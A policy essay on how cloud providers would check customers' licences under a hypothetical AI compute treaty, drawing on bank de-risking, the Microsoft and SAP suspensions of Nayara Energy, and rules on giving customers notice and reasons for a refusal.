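Suppose the developer applied two months ago to renew its AI licence under the treaty, and the licence expired last week. A provider acting only as a clerk must refuse the developer, because the licence isn't in force. This seems harsh if the only reason for the gap is that the licensing authority is slow. But a provider that wanted to help would have to guess whether the authority was going to renew the licence, and it is badly placed to do that.

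Under American administrative law, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity makes a "timely and sufficient" application to renew it, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. This rule covers many other licences, but Congress exempted export controls from it. A treaty could adopt the same rule, with the authority judging whether the application was timely and sufficient and marking the licence "in force, renewal pending" on the register. The provider would then only have to check the register. The treaty should also settle what happens when a licence expires on day 40 of a 60-day run. The simplest rule would be to require a valid licence on the day the run starts and let the run finish unless the authority orders otherwise.

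The second case, a developer with a minority foreign shareholder, shows that even a numerical test can leave the provider to choose the method of calculation. Suppose an investment company owns 40% of the developer, and a firm in a country of concern owns 60% of the investment company. Egan and Heim set the threshold for a beneficial owner at a 25% stake. If the provider multiplies the two stakes, the foreign firm owns 24% of the developer, just below the threshold. If the provider instead attributes the investment company's whole stake to the foreign firm because the firm controls that company, the figure is 40%.

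Under the American remote-access rule, neither figure would normally make the foreign firm the developer's ultimate parent, so the provider could serve the developer. But the provider's due diligence would have found foreign ownership, and it would have to ask who controls the developer. If the investment company appoints two of the five directors and can veto the budget, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to control.

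A fixed percentage would make ownership rules much simpler for cloud providers to apply. The US Treasury, for example, blocks the property of any company in which sanctioned persons together own 50% or more, and it considers only ownership, not control. But a determined buyer can stop at 49% and get control by other means. It would be better for the licensing authority to investigate ownership before it grants a licence. The authority can demand documents that a cloud company can't, and it would only have to do the work once, whereas every provider the developer approached would have to repeat it. Providers would then only need to report any change of ownership they came across.

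In the third case, the developer splits its job across two providers, renting 2,500 H100s from each for 60 days. Each order is within the licence's limit of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but together they exceed it. Neither provider has made a mistake, because each checked that the licence was valid and that its own order was within the limit.

The developer may have a good reason to split the order, such as wanting a backup or needing more chips than either provider has. It might also plan to train on one cluster and run unrelated experiments on the other, in which case no single run would exceed the limit. A provider could see heavy traffic leaving its data centre but not what was happening at the other end. Companies can use the American idea of linked data centres to work out what to ask, but when two competitors own the sites, neither company has the evidence to answer.

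The licensing authority could get that evidence by keeping a running balance for each licence. Every provider would report its bookings against the licence number, and the authority would subtract them from the total. This would work better if licences set the limit in chip-hours instead of operations. The authority would convert operations into chip-hours when it granted the licence, using one published utilisation figure, and a provider would only need to check that the balance covered the order. The developer's original order, for example, was 4,000 chips for 1,440 hours, so the balance would have to be at least 5.76 million H100-hours. The authority would then know where every licensed developer rents its chips, which is commercially sensitive, so it would have to keep the records secure.

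### Letting the authority decide

In the solutions to these cases, the authority always makes the decision and the provider carries it out. The provider would send the authority the licence number, the customer's registered identity and the size of the order. The authority would answer yes or no, and the provider would serve or refuse accordingly.

Governments have already built parts of this. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the American government vets data centres in advance against "detailed and verifiable criteria", so that exporters can rely on its approval. BIS also keeps a list of approved chip designers, chosen by a government committee, which makes it easier for a chip factory to establish what it may export. These schemes show that a company's job becomes simpler when it can rely on an official list. But they approve data centres and designers,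 not individual cloud customers, so they aren't evidence that an authority could handle a stream of orders. Relying on an official list also makes everyone dependent on the authority's timetable. In April, BIS (2026) postponed a transition date in the rules on chip designers only days before it was due.

American gun sales are a closer test. A licensed dealer submits the buyer's details for a background check, in many states directly to the FBI, which tells the dealer to proceed, deny the sale or wait. For most buyers, if the FBI hasn't decided within three business days, federal law allows the dealer to go ahead. The dealer doesn't have to assess the buyer's criminal record, and a buyer who is wrongly denied knows which authority made the decision. But the time limit can let through a buyer who should be denied. In 2015 a man whom the FBI should have rejected bought a pistol this way and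 used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston.

A licensing authority would have to decide what its silence means. If silence counted as approval, a busy authority might let a dangerous training run go ahead, but if it counted as refusal, the authority could block a developer by doing nothing. These risks are not equally likely in every case, so a sensible rule would depend on what the register shows.

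If the developer holds a valid licence and the query is about a detail, such as the name of a subsidiary, the provider could treat two working days without an answer as a yes. If the register shows no licence, the provider should wait for an answer.

The provider would still exercise some judgment under this design. It would have to check that the person placing the order represents the licensed company, because a valid number could have been stolen. It would also have to notice when a job looks different from the one the authority approved, for example when an order described as serving a finished model behaves like a training run. In both cases the provider could report what it had seen and leave the conclusion to the authority.

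Emergencies are more difficult, because the provider may have to act before anyone answers. If an intruder takes over the developer's account on a Saturday night, waiting until Monday could be worse than a mistaken pause. The law could allow the provider to pause a job for up to 48 hours if it immediately told the authority and the customer. The pause would end automatically unless the authority confirmed it, because a provider that could pause jobs indefinitely would keep the power that the design is supposed to remove. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so in a short pause they would usually lose time and rent but not their work.

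The authority would therefore need staff on duty at all hours, a register that it updates as soon as a licence changes, and the power to settle a question of identity or workload within a day or two. Existing export licensing is much slower. BIS's general regulations allow it 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion and 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the President. A data centre that applied on the first day of the remote-access rule's 90-day period could wait until the last day for an answer, and the developer in A has only ten days before its run.

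A provider's mistake can also become an official refusal. If the provider assumes too high a utilisation and tells the authority that the order exceeds the licence's limit, the authority will refuse it. The mistake may then be harder to correct because it looks like a licensing decision. The authority should at least send the developer the figures it relied on. Setting the limit in chip-hours would prevent this mistake, but not a wrong identity match or a misleading description of the job.

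Finally, the authority's approval lifts the ban but doesn't oblige the provider to take the customer, just as a gun dealer may turn away a buyer whom the FBI has cleared. Unless the treaty or national law adds a duty to serve licensed developers, the provider can still refuse the developer in A because it thinks the business isn't worth the legal risk.

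## Why companies refuse more customers than the rules require

Over-refusal means turning away customers the rules allow because refusing them is safer for the company. Even a careful, well-meaning provider will do this if it loses much more from wrongly serving a customer than from wrongly refusing one. A provider that turns away the developer in A over legal risk may well believe that the developer's licence is valid.

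### The provider's calculation

Let p be the provider's estimate of the probability that a customer is unlicensed. Let L be what the provider would lose by serving an unlicensed customer, including fines and legal costs, and let m be its profit from the order. It refuses when the expected loss is greater than the profit:

p × L > m

The figures here are invented. Suppose the developer's order would earn the provider $5 million, and serving an unlicensed customer would cost it $250 million. (At $2.50 per chip-hour, 4,000 chips for 60 days would bring in $14.4 million, so a profit of $5 million is plausible.) The provider would refuse any customer it thought had more than a 2% chance (5 ÷ 250) of being unlicensed, so it would turn away one it thought was 97% likely to hold a valid licence.

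Now suppose 1,000 customers place orders like this one, and 10 of them are unlicensed. Without any check, each customer has a 1% chance of being unlicensed. That is below the cut-off, so the provider serves all 1,000. Then it adopts a check that catches 90% of unlicensed customers and wrongly flags 5% of licensed ones:

- unlicensed customers flagged: 10 × 90% = 9
- licensed customers flagged: 990 × 5% = 49.5
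- total flagged: about 58
- share of flagged customers who are unlicensed: 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%

A flag is therefore wrong about 85% of the time. The provider still refuses every flagged customer, because the expected loss from serving one is about $38 million, against a profit of $5 million. It turns away about 49 licensed customers in order to stop nine unlicensed ones.

If $250 million is a fair estimate of the harm an unlicensed run does to everyone, refusing the whole flagged group is the better policy unless a wrongful refusal costs the average licensed customer more than about $40 million. A start-up with only enough money for one attempt at training its model might lose that much. But the provider's formula doesn't include the customer's loss, so the provider would refuse the group whether that loss was $4 million or $400 million.

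A second check might not help much. Suppose the provider reviews the flagged customers again using different evidence, and the review clears 90% of the licensed ones and catches 90% of the unlicensed ones. Among the customers it clears, p is just under 2%, so the provider would serve them. But serving them would earn it only about $2 million in total after expected losses and before paying for the reviews. If each review cost more than about $38,000, the provider would make more money by refusing everyone the first check flagged.

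A government could make the provider less cautious by fining it for wrongful refusals, or by lowering L with a safe harbour, which protects companies that have followed set steps from penalties. Either change would lead the provider to serve more customers, both licensed and unlicensed. If L fell below about $32 million, for example, the provider would serve all 58 flagged customers, including the nine without licences. Better information, by contrast, can let the provider accept licensed customers while still refusing unlicensed ones. This is a good reason for the licensing authority to answer providers' queries, because a reliable answer would bring p close to zero for most licensed customers.

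### What happened in banking

The best evidence on over-refusal comes from banks' money-laundering checks. Some banks practise "de-risking", which means they drop or refuse whole classes of customers instead of managing each customer's risk. Rosenberg called this inconsistent with the risk-based approach behind American and global anti-money-laundering rules (*Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, 2023).

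The best measurements are of correspondent banking, in which a bank provides accounts and payment services to foreign banks. A bank in Fiji, for example, may need a correspondent to send dollars to New York. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, an international committee of central banks, identified active relationships from messages on SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment instructions. The number of relationships worldwide fell by about 25% between 2011 and 2020, according to WOCCU's *Correspondent Banking Relationships Continue to Decline*.

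The losses varied by region. Between 2011 and 2022, the count fell by 19% in Northern America, 34% in Africa, 52% in the Caribbean and 63% in Melanesia, the part of the Pacific that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea (CPMI 2023). Melanesia's count for dollar payments fell by 76%. The average Melanesian country had direct banking links with 59 other countries in 2011 and 29 in 2022.

Small economies didn't always do worse than larger ones. In another of the committee's comparisons, countries with a GDP below $10 billion lost about 20% of their foreign counterparties on average, and those between $100 billion and $1 trillion lost about 22%. Only countries above $1 trillion did clearly better, losing 12%. A country's location and reputation for risk may therefore have mattered more than its size.

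The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identifies three groups with the most serious problems: small and medium-sized firms that transmit money, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents. Most of these customers bring a bank little profit and are expensive to check. When they lose their accounts, it becomes harder for migrants to send money home and for charities to deliver disaster relief.

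De-risking can also undermine the purpose of the rules by driving payments out of the regulated financial system, as Rosenberg pointed out. Similarly, a licensed AI developer that every provider in the treaty countries had refused might rent chips in a country outside the treaty, where nobody would monitor the run.

These figures show how far banks withdrew, but not how often they were wrong to do so. Some of the relationships they ended may have carried a serious risk of money laundering, and others may have closed because two banks merged, so over-refusal accounts for an unknown share of the total.

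### Regulation or low profit?

People have argued for years about why banks withdrew. Treasury officials used to attribute account closures to normal market forces, while banks referred complaints back to the Treasury, according to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*. In its 2023 strategy, which Congress had ordered, the Treasury concluded that profitability was the primary factor, and added that profitability depends partly on the cost of complying with money-laundering rules.

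Two legal commentaries found this unconvincing. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argues that the Treasury downplayed the government's own role. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* calls the explanation arguably circular, since the customers are unprofitable largely because banks must run costly checks on them.

Once the cost of checks, c, is included, the bank refuses a customer when p × L + c > m. Suppose a remittance firm would bring a bank $20,000 a year before compliance costs, and the required checks cost $25,000. The bank will drop the firm even if it is certain that the firm is honest. The Treasury can correctly call this a decision about profit, and its critics can correctly call it an effect of regulation.

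In at least some places, banks evidently didn't lose their foreign correspondent banks for lack of payments to send. In Barbados, the number of foreign counterparties fell by 48% between 2011 and 2022, while the number of payments rose by 52%. The data don't include the profit on each relationship or the cost of checking it, so they don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

The evidence that banks respond to penalties is better. American regulators barely enforced the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, as Egan and Heim recount. They also cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Regulation probably contributed a good deal to de-risking, through both L and c, although the Boston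 case concerns filing reports rather than refusing customers.

### Attempts to reverse it

The Treasury's 2023 recommendations included training bank examiners to consider the effects of de-risking, looking for ways to give charities and money transmitters longer notice of account closures, and tracking how many of these customers banks kept. It expected the recommendations to help in combination, but acknowledged that none was likely to be "transformative on its own".

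The Financial Action Task Force changed its global standards in February 2025. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, according to FATF (2025). Supervisors must take into account what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, so that they don't push the bank into "overcompliance". The Task Force also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the standards, and defined a proportionate measure as one that matches the level of risk and effectively reduces the risk. Non-binding guidance with examples from different countries followed in June, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025).

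In the formula, simpler checks reduce c and more lenient supervision reduces L, so the changes address the right incentives. They affect a bank only once its own country adopts them and its supervisors change their behaviour. It will also be hard to tell whether they have worked, because the CPMI's commitment to publish annual data on correspondent banking ended with the figures for 2022.

American policy has since focused on a different complaint, which critics call "debanking": that banks close accounts because they dislike a customer's politics or industry. President Trump ordered regulators to investigate it in August 2025. That December, a preliminary review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that large banks had restricted whole industries' access to banking between 2020 and 2023, often to protect their own reputations (OCC,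 2025).

In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule, in force since 9 June, that bars their examiners from penalising banks over "reputation risk" or encouraging them to close accounts because of customers' political views. In the published explanation (FDIC 2026), the agencies concede that they had never been able to explain clearly how banks should measure this risk, and that their staff's personal views had sometimes influenced decisions. They add that banks which dropped customers to satisfy examiners gave up profitable business. This is an unusually direct admission that supervision can lead banks to refuse too many customers, though it came from regulators carrying out a president's policy and it concerns reputation, not money laundering.

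The FDIC states in its summary that the rule doesn't require a bank to serve anyone. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that the bureau may be constrained by the limits of its authority.

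The OCC published a longer report in October 2026, after examining nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents from nine large banks. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes cases on both sides of American politics. PNC declined credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One declined to serve groups that supported abortion rights as well as a gun rights organisation. The OCC couldn't determine how common such refusals were or what they had cost customers.

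So far, the American measures have produced documented cases and new limits on examiners, but it is unknown whether they have restored many customers' access. The October report covers decisions up to September 2025, before the new rule, so it can't show whether the rule works. JPMorgan Chase agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious, but banks still face penalties for missing money laundering. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* raises the difficulty that they may now also get into trouble for having been too strict.

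The OCC also warned that banks could use money-laundering rules as a "pretext" for refusing customers they disliked for other reasons. A cloud provider could use an AI licence rule the same way, particularly if the rule listed vague warning signs such as "significant ties" to a country.

### Which cloud customers would lose out

Cloud providers should have less reason than banks to over-refuse. A bank has no official list of honest customers, so it has to judge the risk itself. Under a treaty AI licence, a cloud provider could check a register of licences, and much of the remaining uncertainty would be about the customer's identity and ownership and the size of the job.

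The customers also differ. Banks mostly dropped small customers, while a cloud provider might receive orders from both a university group and a frontier developer. The cut-off, m ÷ L, depends on how much each order is worth. The table keeps the same invented check and L of $250 million. Roughly 941 customers pass the check and one of them is unlicensed, so p for that group is about 0.1%.

| Invented customer | Profit from order | Refused if p is above | If it passes the check (p ≈ 0.1%) | If flagged (p ≈ 15%) |
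|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | $50,000 | 0.02% | Refused | Refused |
| Developer in A | $5 million | 2% | Served | Refused |
| Frontier developer | $100 million | 40% | Served | Served |

The formula implies that the provider would refuse the university group even after it had passed the check, as banks did with small remittance firms, and would serve the frontier developer even after it was flagged. For a treaty meant to control the largest training runs, wrongly serving the frontier developer could be the more dangerous mistake. However, there is no direct evidence yet that cloud companies are too lenient with their largest customers.

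The result also depends on L being the same for every customer. In practice, an unlicensed frontier run would probably bring a much larger penalty than an unlicensed university project. If penalties rose in exact proportion to the profit from an order, the cut-off would be 2% for all three customers. Treaty drafters could therefore remove much of the bias by scaling penalties to the size of the order. The cost of checking customers would still make small orders less attractive, since tracing the owners of a small company may take as long as tracing those of a large one.

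A shortage of chips would make providers stricter. If the provider could rent the developer's 4,000 chips to someone else after three idle days, refusing the developer would cost it about $250,000 instead of $5 million. The cut-off for refusing a customer would drop from a 2% risk to 0.1%, which is about the risk that remains after a customer passes the check. A frontier developer would be harder to replace, so a shortage would probably hurt medium-sized customers more.

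A high computation threshold would keep most small customers out of the scheme. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to start at the level of models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so that only companies able to bear the burden would face checks. But they expected more developers to cross it as training runs grew, and thought more efficient training methods might require governments to lower it. Providers might also check smaller orders in case they were parts of a larger run.

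A start-up's short record can look suspicious. The technology newsletter Interconnected, which supported customer checks for cloud companies before President Biden's 2023 order, suggested that an unknown new customer using AI chips should trigger an automatic report to the government. Although this would require only a report, a cautious provider might refuse a small order rather than explain it to a regulator. The newsletter also argued that start-ups would benefit if cloud companies took on compliance work that few start-ups could afford. That seems right for start-ups that pass the checks.

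Developers in poorer countries could have the most trouble. Egan and Heim suggest treating it as a warning sign if a customer is from a country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A provider would therefore report a university in Myanmar whatever the university planned to train. Elsewhere the problem may be poor records. Suppose a country's company register is so incomplete that the check wrongly flags 20% of its licensed developers, rather than the 5% it would flag with good records. If 100 developers there place orders like the one from A, and one of them is unlicensed, the provider will refuse about 20 licensed developers instead of about five.

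Governments can add to the inequality themselves. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, so a Malaysian data centre company may have to wait for a chip licence while an American competitor in the same city does not. Local companies might otherwise have served the customers that the hyperscalers refused. Similarly, *Blame game*, a study of correspondent banking, concludes that countries that lost correspondent banks had few alternatives because banks in the Global North still control the main infrastructure.

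If the licensing authority checked ownership and funding itself and charged small applicants little or nothing, a provider would have much less to gain from refusing a small developer whose papers take a long time to verify.

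## Notice and reasons for a refusal

A developer that a provider has refused can correct a mistake only if it finds out what the mistake was. Three duties would help it do so, and a law can impose any of them without the others.

Notice means telling the customer which services the provider is refusing and when the refusal takes effect. A customer with notice can save its data, look for another provider or go to court before it loses access. A statement of reasons is a written account of the facts and the rule behind the refusal. It lets the customer judge whether the refusal was wrong, and whether to complain to the provider or to the licensing authority. Disclosure of evidence means giving the customer the documents or data used to establish those facts, so that it can show that the facts are wrong or concern someone else.

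If the provider tells the developer in A only that it can't supply the 4,000 chips, the developer has had notice. It can try other providers, but any of them might run the same check and get the same wrong answer. With reasons and evidence, it could do more:

| What went wrong | What the reasons would state | What the evidence could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity match | An owner's name is on a sanctions list | The listed person has a different date of birth |
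| Wrong utilisation figure | At 40% utilisation, the run would exceed the licence's limit | The provider took the 40% from another customer's job |
| Register out of date | The register shows no licence in force | The entry is older than the renewal |

Reasons alone might be enough in the utilisation case, because the developer can compare the provider's 40% with its own measurements. They would also help in the identity case if the provider named the list entry, since sanctions lists are mostly public.

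### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The Indian company Nayara Energy runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union adopted new sanctions against Russia and put Nayara on its asset-freeze list. No one bound by EU law may make money or "economic resources" available to a listed company, and the European Commission's guidance treats services as a possible economic resource, as Christakis (2025) explains in *When Governments Pull the Plug*.

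Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other services. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, employees couldn't reach their official email or the company data they needed for daily work, and Nayara turned to the Indian firm Rediff so that they could communicate. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted "without prior notice, consultation or recourse", and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*). This is Nayara's account, and Microsoft's later statement doesn't address the complaint about notice.

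Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for interim relief, a temporary order restoring the services. Only Nayara's lawyers appeared on 28 July, and the court's first order required Microsoft to answer on 30 July (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). Microsoft restored all the services at 10 a.m. that day, before the hearing. ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025) dates the suspension to 28 July, which would make the outage two days long, but Hydrocarbon Processing implies that it began earlier.

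No court decided whether Microsoft owed Nayara notice. The court closed the case without ruling on the dispute, left both sides' arguments open and allowed Nayara to file again if necessary (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr*, 2025), although Nayara announced that the court had decided in its favour. A week later the Delhi High Court let Nayara send Microsoft a list of any remaining grievances, which Microsoft would have to address.

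Microsoft's reasons for changing its mind are also unclear. It said it was discussing with the EU how to continue the service. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft either to cut Nayara off or to restore its service, and no published licence or letter of assurance. He thinks the suspension probably began as a precaution. EU sanctions bind the European subsidiaries of foreign companies, and a multinational whose staff and software are spread across countries may find it safest to suspend a customer everywhere and work out afterwards what the law permits. This explanation fits the incentives to over-refuse, but it is still an inference about what happened inside Microsoft.

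Nayara knew why the EU had listed it, because the EU had published its reasons. It apparently didn't know why an American company's Indian subsidiary thought an EU rule applied to services in India. A cloud provider's statement of reasons should therefore explain both why the rule binds the provider and why it covers the customer. The developer in A would need the same explanation from a provider in B with machines in C.

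Written notice also creates a record that a suspension took place. Without that record, people can disagree about whether it happened at all, as they did when the International Criminal Court's prosecutor reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025.

### What reasons did for Nayara in the SAP case

The German software company SAP also stopped serving Nayara, and its messages are on the court record. On 24 July 2025, SAP's Indian subsidiary emailed Nayara to say that Nayara's licence had become inactive because of an "export issue". In a second email that day, the subsidiary said that EU sanctions prevented it from providing support. Nayara objected on 29 August, and SAP sent a fuller explanation on 2 September. Bansal (2025), the judge in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, quotes this explanation in his order. In it, SAP named the EU regulation, said it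 had to comply because it was headquartered in the EU, and confirmed that it had matched Nayara to the entry on the list.

That is a reasonable statement of reasons, but it came 40 days after the suspension. If the developer in A had to wait as long, it would receive the explanation 30 days after its run was due to start.

SAP's explanation gave the two sides specific points to argue. Nayara's lawyers replied that the contract was between two Indian companies and governed by Indian law, and that the EU regulation didn't apply to services supplied in India. SAP answered that it couldn't provide the support without its German parent and that its officials could go to prison in Germany for breaking the sanctions. Justice Bansal refused an urgent order in September 2025 because this was "not a straightforward issue" (Jha, in *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*).

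A year later, on 21 September 2026, another judge of the same court, Justice Vikas Mahajan, ordered SAP India to restore the services, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). He held that, on a first view, the suspension breached a contract that gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. The order was interim, so SAP could still win the main case. In November the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026), reported an order that the software support continue.

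Microsoft, which by Nayara's account had explained nothing, restored Nayara's services within days. SAP had explained itself fairly well, but Nayara waited about 14 months for an order against it. The two cases are not fully comparable, because SAP had a German parent and more to fear from EU law, but they suggest that reasons are of limited use unless someone can act on them quickly. The delay mattered because Nayara couldn't simply buy another system. It told the court that SAP's software had been built into every part of its business over 18 years (Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*).

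### When the reason is correct

Sometimes the customer can't dispute the reason and mainly needs time. Christakis describes the Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank whose Russian parent, Alfa Bank, came under American and British sanctions in 2022. The EU had not directly sanctioned the Dutch bank, but other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers indicated that they couldn't keep serving it. It went bankrupt that April although it was solvent. The suppliers' reasons were already known, so more detailed letters would have changed little. Longer notice might have allowed the bank to move its data or close in an orderly way, though probably not to survive without access to its money.

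Adobe's withdrawal from Venezuela ended better. In October 2019 Adobe announced it would shut off its cloud software there to comply with an American executive order, and gave users about three weeks to download their files. Within weeks, after talks with the US government, it obtained a licence and restored the service. Christakis calls this a case of suspending first and getting a licence later. The notice period let users protect their work while Adobe sought the licence.

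Christakis points out that sanctions have rarely led companies to suspend core digital services, and that the few suspensions were narrow. Under a treaty AI licence, cloud providers would routinely refuse service, so improvised talks with officials after each refusal would be much harder to sustain.

### What cloud contracts promise

A developer seeking a right to notice would look first to its contract. In 2025, Amazon's standard customer agreement for its cloud service let Amazon end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. But Amazon could suspend a customer as soon as it gave notice if it determined that the customer's use could expose Amazon to liability. After giving notice, it could end the contract just as quickly to comply with the law or a government request. The agreement required Amazon to give notice but not to explain its decision.

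Google's standard cloud terms from the same year were somewhat more generous. A customer that broke Google's acceptable-use policy normally had 24 hours after a warning to correct the violation. Google could still suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believed the law required suspension. If the customer asked, Google would state the basis for the suspension as soon as reasonably possible, unless the law forbade it.

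Either company could therefore have cut off the developer in A on the day it became worried about the licence. Google's terms would have entitled the developer to ask for the "basis" of that decision, but the word is vague, and a reply as short as SAP's "export issue" might have been enough. Neither contract required the company to disclose its evidence.

Customers that spend a lot often negotiate their own terms, and a developer renting 4,000 H100s might be able to. It should ask the provider to promise to give reasons for a refusal within a fixed time and to state which countries' laws can justify one. Recent Indian rulings suggest that such wording matters. *Sanctions 2026* (Mehrotra, Agrawal and Goel, 2026) describes a tribunal that rejected American sanctions as an excuse for not paying an Indian company, because the companies, the goods and the governing law were all Indian. In June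 2026, however, the Gauhati High Court accepted a bank's refusal to process payments linked to ships owned by a sanctioned Iranian company. The documents there required compliance with sanctions, and the customer had also made incorrect disclosures.

A developer that signs a broad promise to comply with all export and sanctions laws may therefore have a weak claim later. A university group is unlikely to have the bargaining power to change the standard terms, so any right to reasons will have to come from legislation.

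### Europe's duty to explain

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host information to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions, including suspending an account or ending a service. The statement must describe the restriction and how long it will last, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge it. The user must receive it no later than the day the restriction begins.

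The Act covers cloud companies, because its preamble names cloud computing as an example of hosting. It also protects users in the EU wherever the provider has its headquarters. If A were an EU country, the developer could rely on the Act against a provider in B.

But the duty applies only when the provider acts because information the user supplied is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The law's drafters had posts, videos and web pages in mind. A provider that refuses the developer for lack of a licence objects to the developer's legal status, and may not yet have received any data from the developer.

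A lawyer could try to get around this by arguing that training code becomes illegal content when an unlicensed developer uploads it for a run, since the Act's definition includes information that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to. The argument is a little stronger if the provider stops a run halfway, because by then the provider is hosting the developer's code and data. It is still strained, and it would not cover the developer in A, whose run never started. Treaty drafters who want refused developers to receive reasons should write that duty into the treaty or national law, and could copy most of Article 17's list of what a statement of reasons must contain.

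Article 17 also doesn't apply when an authority has ordered the provider to act against illegal content. A separate article requires the provider to tell the user about the order and include reasons. A licence scheme needs a similar rule. If the licensing authority only answers "no" to a provider's query, the provider has no reasons to give the user, so the authority should write them and the provider should pass them on.

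### Britain's rules on closing accounts

British law has gone further for payment accounts, where customers had complained for years about banks closing accounts without saying why. For open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank or other payment company must generally give at least 90 days' notice before ending the contract. It must also explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain. Exceptions apply, for example, when the company reasonably suspects serious crime or when another law forbids it to give the reason.

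The closure itself triggers these rules, so the customer doesn't have to show that the bank objected to particular information. In that respect the rules are a better model for AI licences than Article 17. But they protect business customers less, since a payment company and a larger firm can generally agree that this part of the payment rules won't apply to them. A mid-sized AI developer might lose its protection that way.

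The 90-day notice period would be too long for an AI licence. The developer's run was due to start in ten days and last for 60, so it would end on day 70. If a provider had to keep serving an unlicensed developer throughout the notice period, the developer could finish the run that the treaty was meant to prevent. A long notice period makes more sense for the developer's other services, such as stored data and email, which pose no comparable danger.

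For the run itself, a treaty could require the provider to tell the developer as soon as it finds a problem, without requiring it to continue service. The provider should check the licence when it takes the booking rather than in the last fortnight before the run. An early check might give the developer weeks to correct a mistake without undermining the treaty's purpose.

### The case for secrecy

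Explaining a refusal can help dishonest customers avoid detection. If a provider tells a developer that it noticed unusual traffic between two data centres, the developer may disguise the traffic next time. An exact account of how the provider recognises a training run would show developers how to hide one.

Governments also have sources to protect. Suppose an informant has told country B that a hostile state secretly controls the developer's largest investor. If B discloses what the informant said, the investor may work out who the informant was. To avoid this, B might prefer to give no reasons at all, or to stop sharing its intelligence with the licensing authority.

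An explanation could also warn a suspect during an investigation. Money-laundering law bans such warnings, known as "tipping off". In Britain, bank staff can go to prison for up to two years for revealing that the bank has reported a customer's suspected money laundering, if this is likely to harm an investigation. American law forbids a bank to tell the people involved in a transaction that it has reported them. A treaty that required cloud providers to report suspicious developers would probably include a similar ban.

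Such secrecy can be costly for the customer. In 2006 and 2007 HSBC delayed several payments for Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, because it suspected money laundering, and declined to give him a full explanation. He claimed that the delays had led the Zimbabwean authorities to seize his assets and that he had lost more than $300 million. The English High Court dismissed his claim in 2012, accepting that the bank's suspicion was genuine and that the bank could withhold information that might tip him off.

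These arguments justify only limited secrecy. A tipping-off ban stops a bank from revealing a report or an investigation, but the bank can still tell a customer that it is closing the account. The refusal itself will also alert a developer, because one that suddenly loses 4,000 chips will realise that someone has doubts about it. To keep a suspect from noticing anything, the provider would have to go on serving it, which an AI treaty could rarely allow. After a refusal, secrecy can still hide the specific suspicion, so the developer won't know whether the problem is its investor, its paperwork or its estimate of the computation.

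Most mistakes in a licence scheme would not involve secret information. The licence number, the limit, the size of the order and the utilisation figure are either in the developer's own papers or should be in a published rule. A provider could tell a customer that it assumed 40% utilisation without revealing anything useful.

### Ways to explain without revealing everything

As a compromise, the authority could give its reasons without revealing its sources. It could tell the developer that it believes a firm in a country of concern controls the investment company that owns 40% of the developer's shares, without saying where the information came from. The developer could respond with the shareholder agreement and the record of board votes. This works less well when only two or three people could have known the fact, because the allegation itself identifies the informant.

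Another option is to delay the reasons. American courts can order a cloud company not to tell customers that the government has demanded their data. Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these orders in 2016, reporting that it had received 2,576 in 18 months, about two-thirds of them with no end date. In 2017 the department told prosecutors to generally seek orders lasting a year or less, and Microsoft dropped the case. Officials evidently had little reason to end the secrecy when an order had no time limit.

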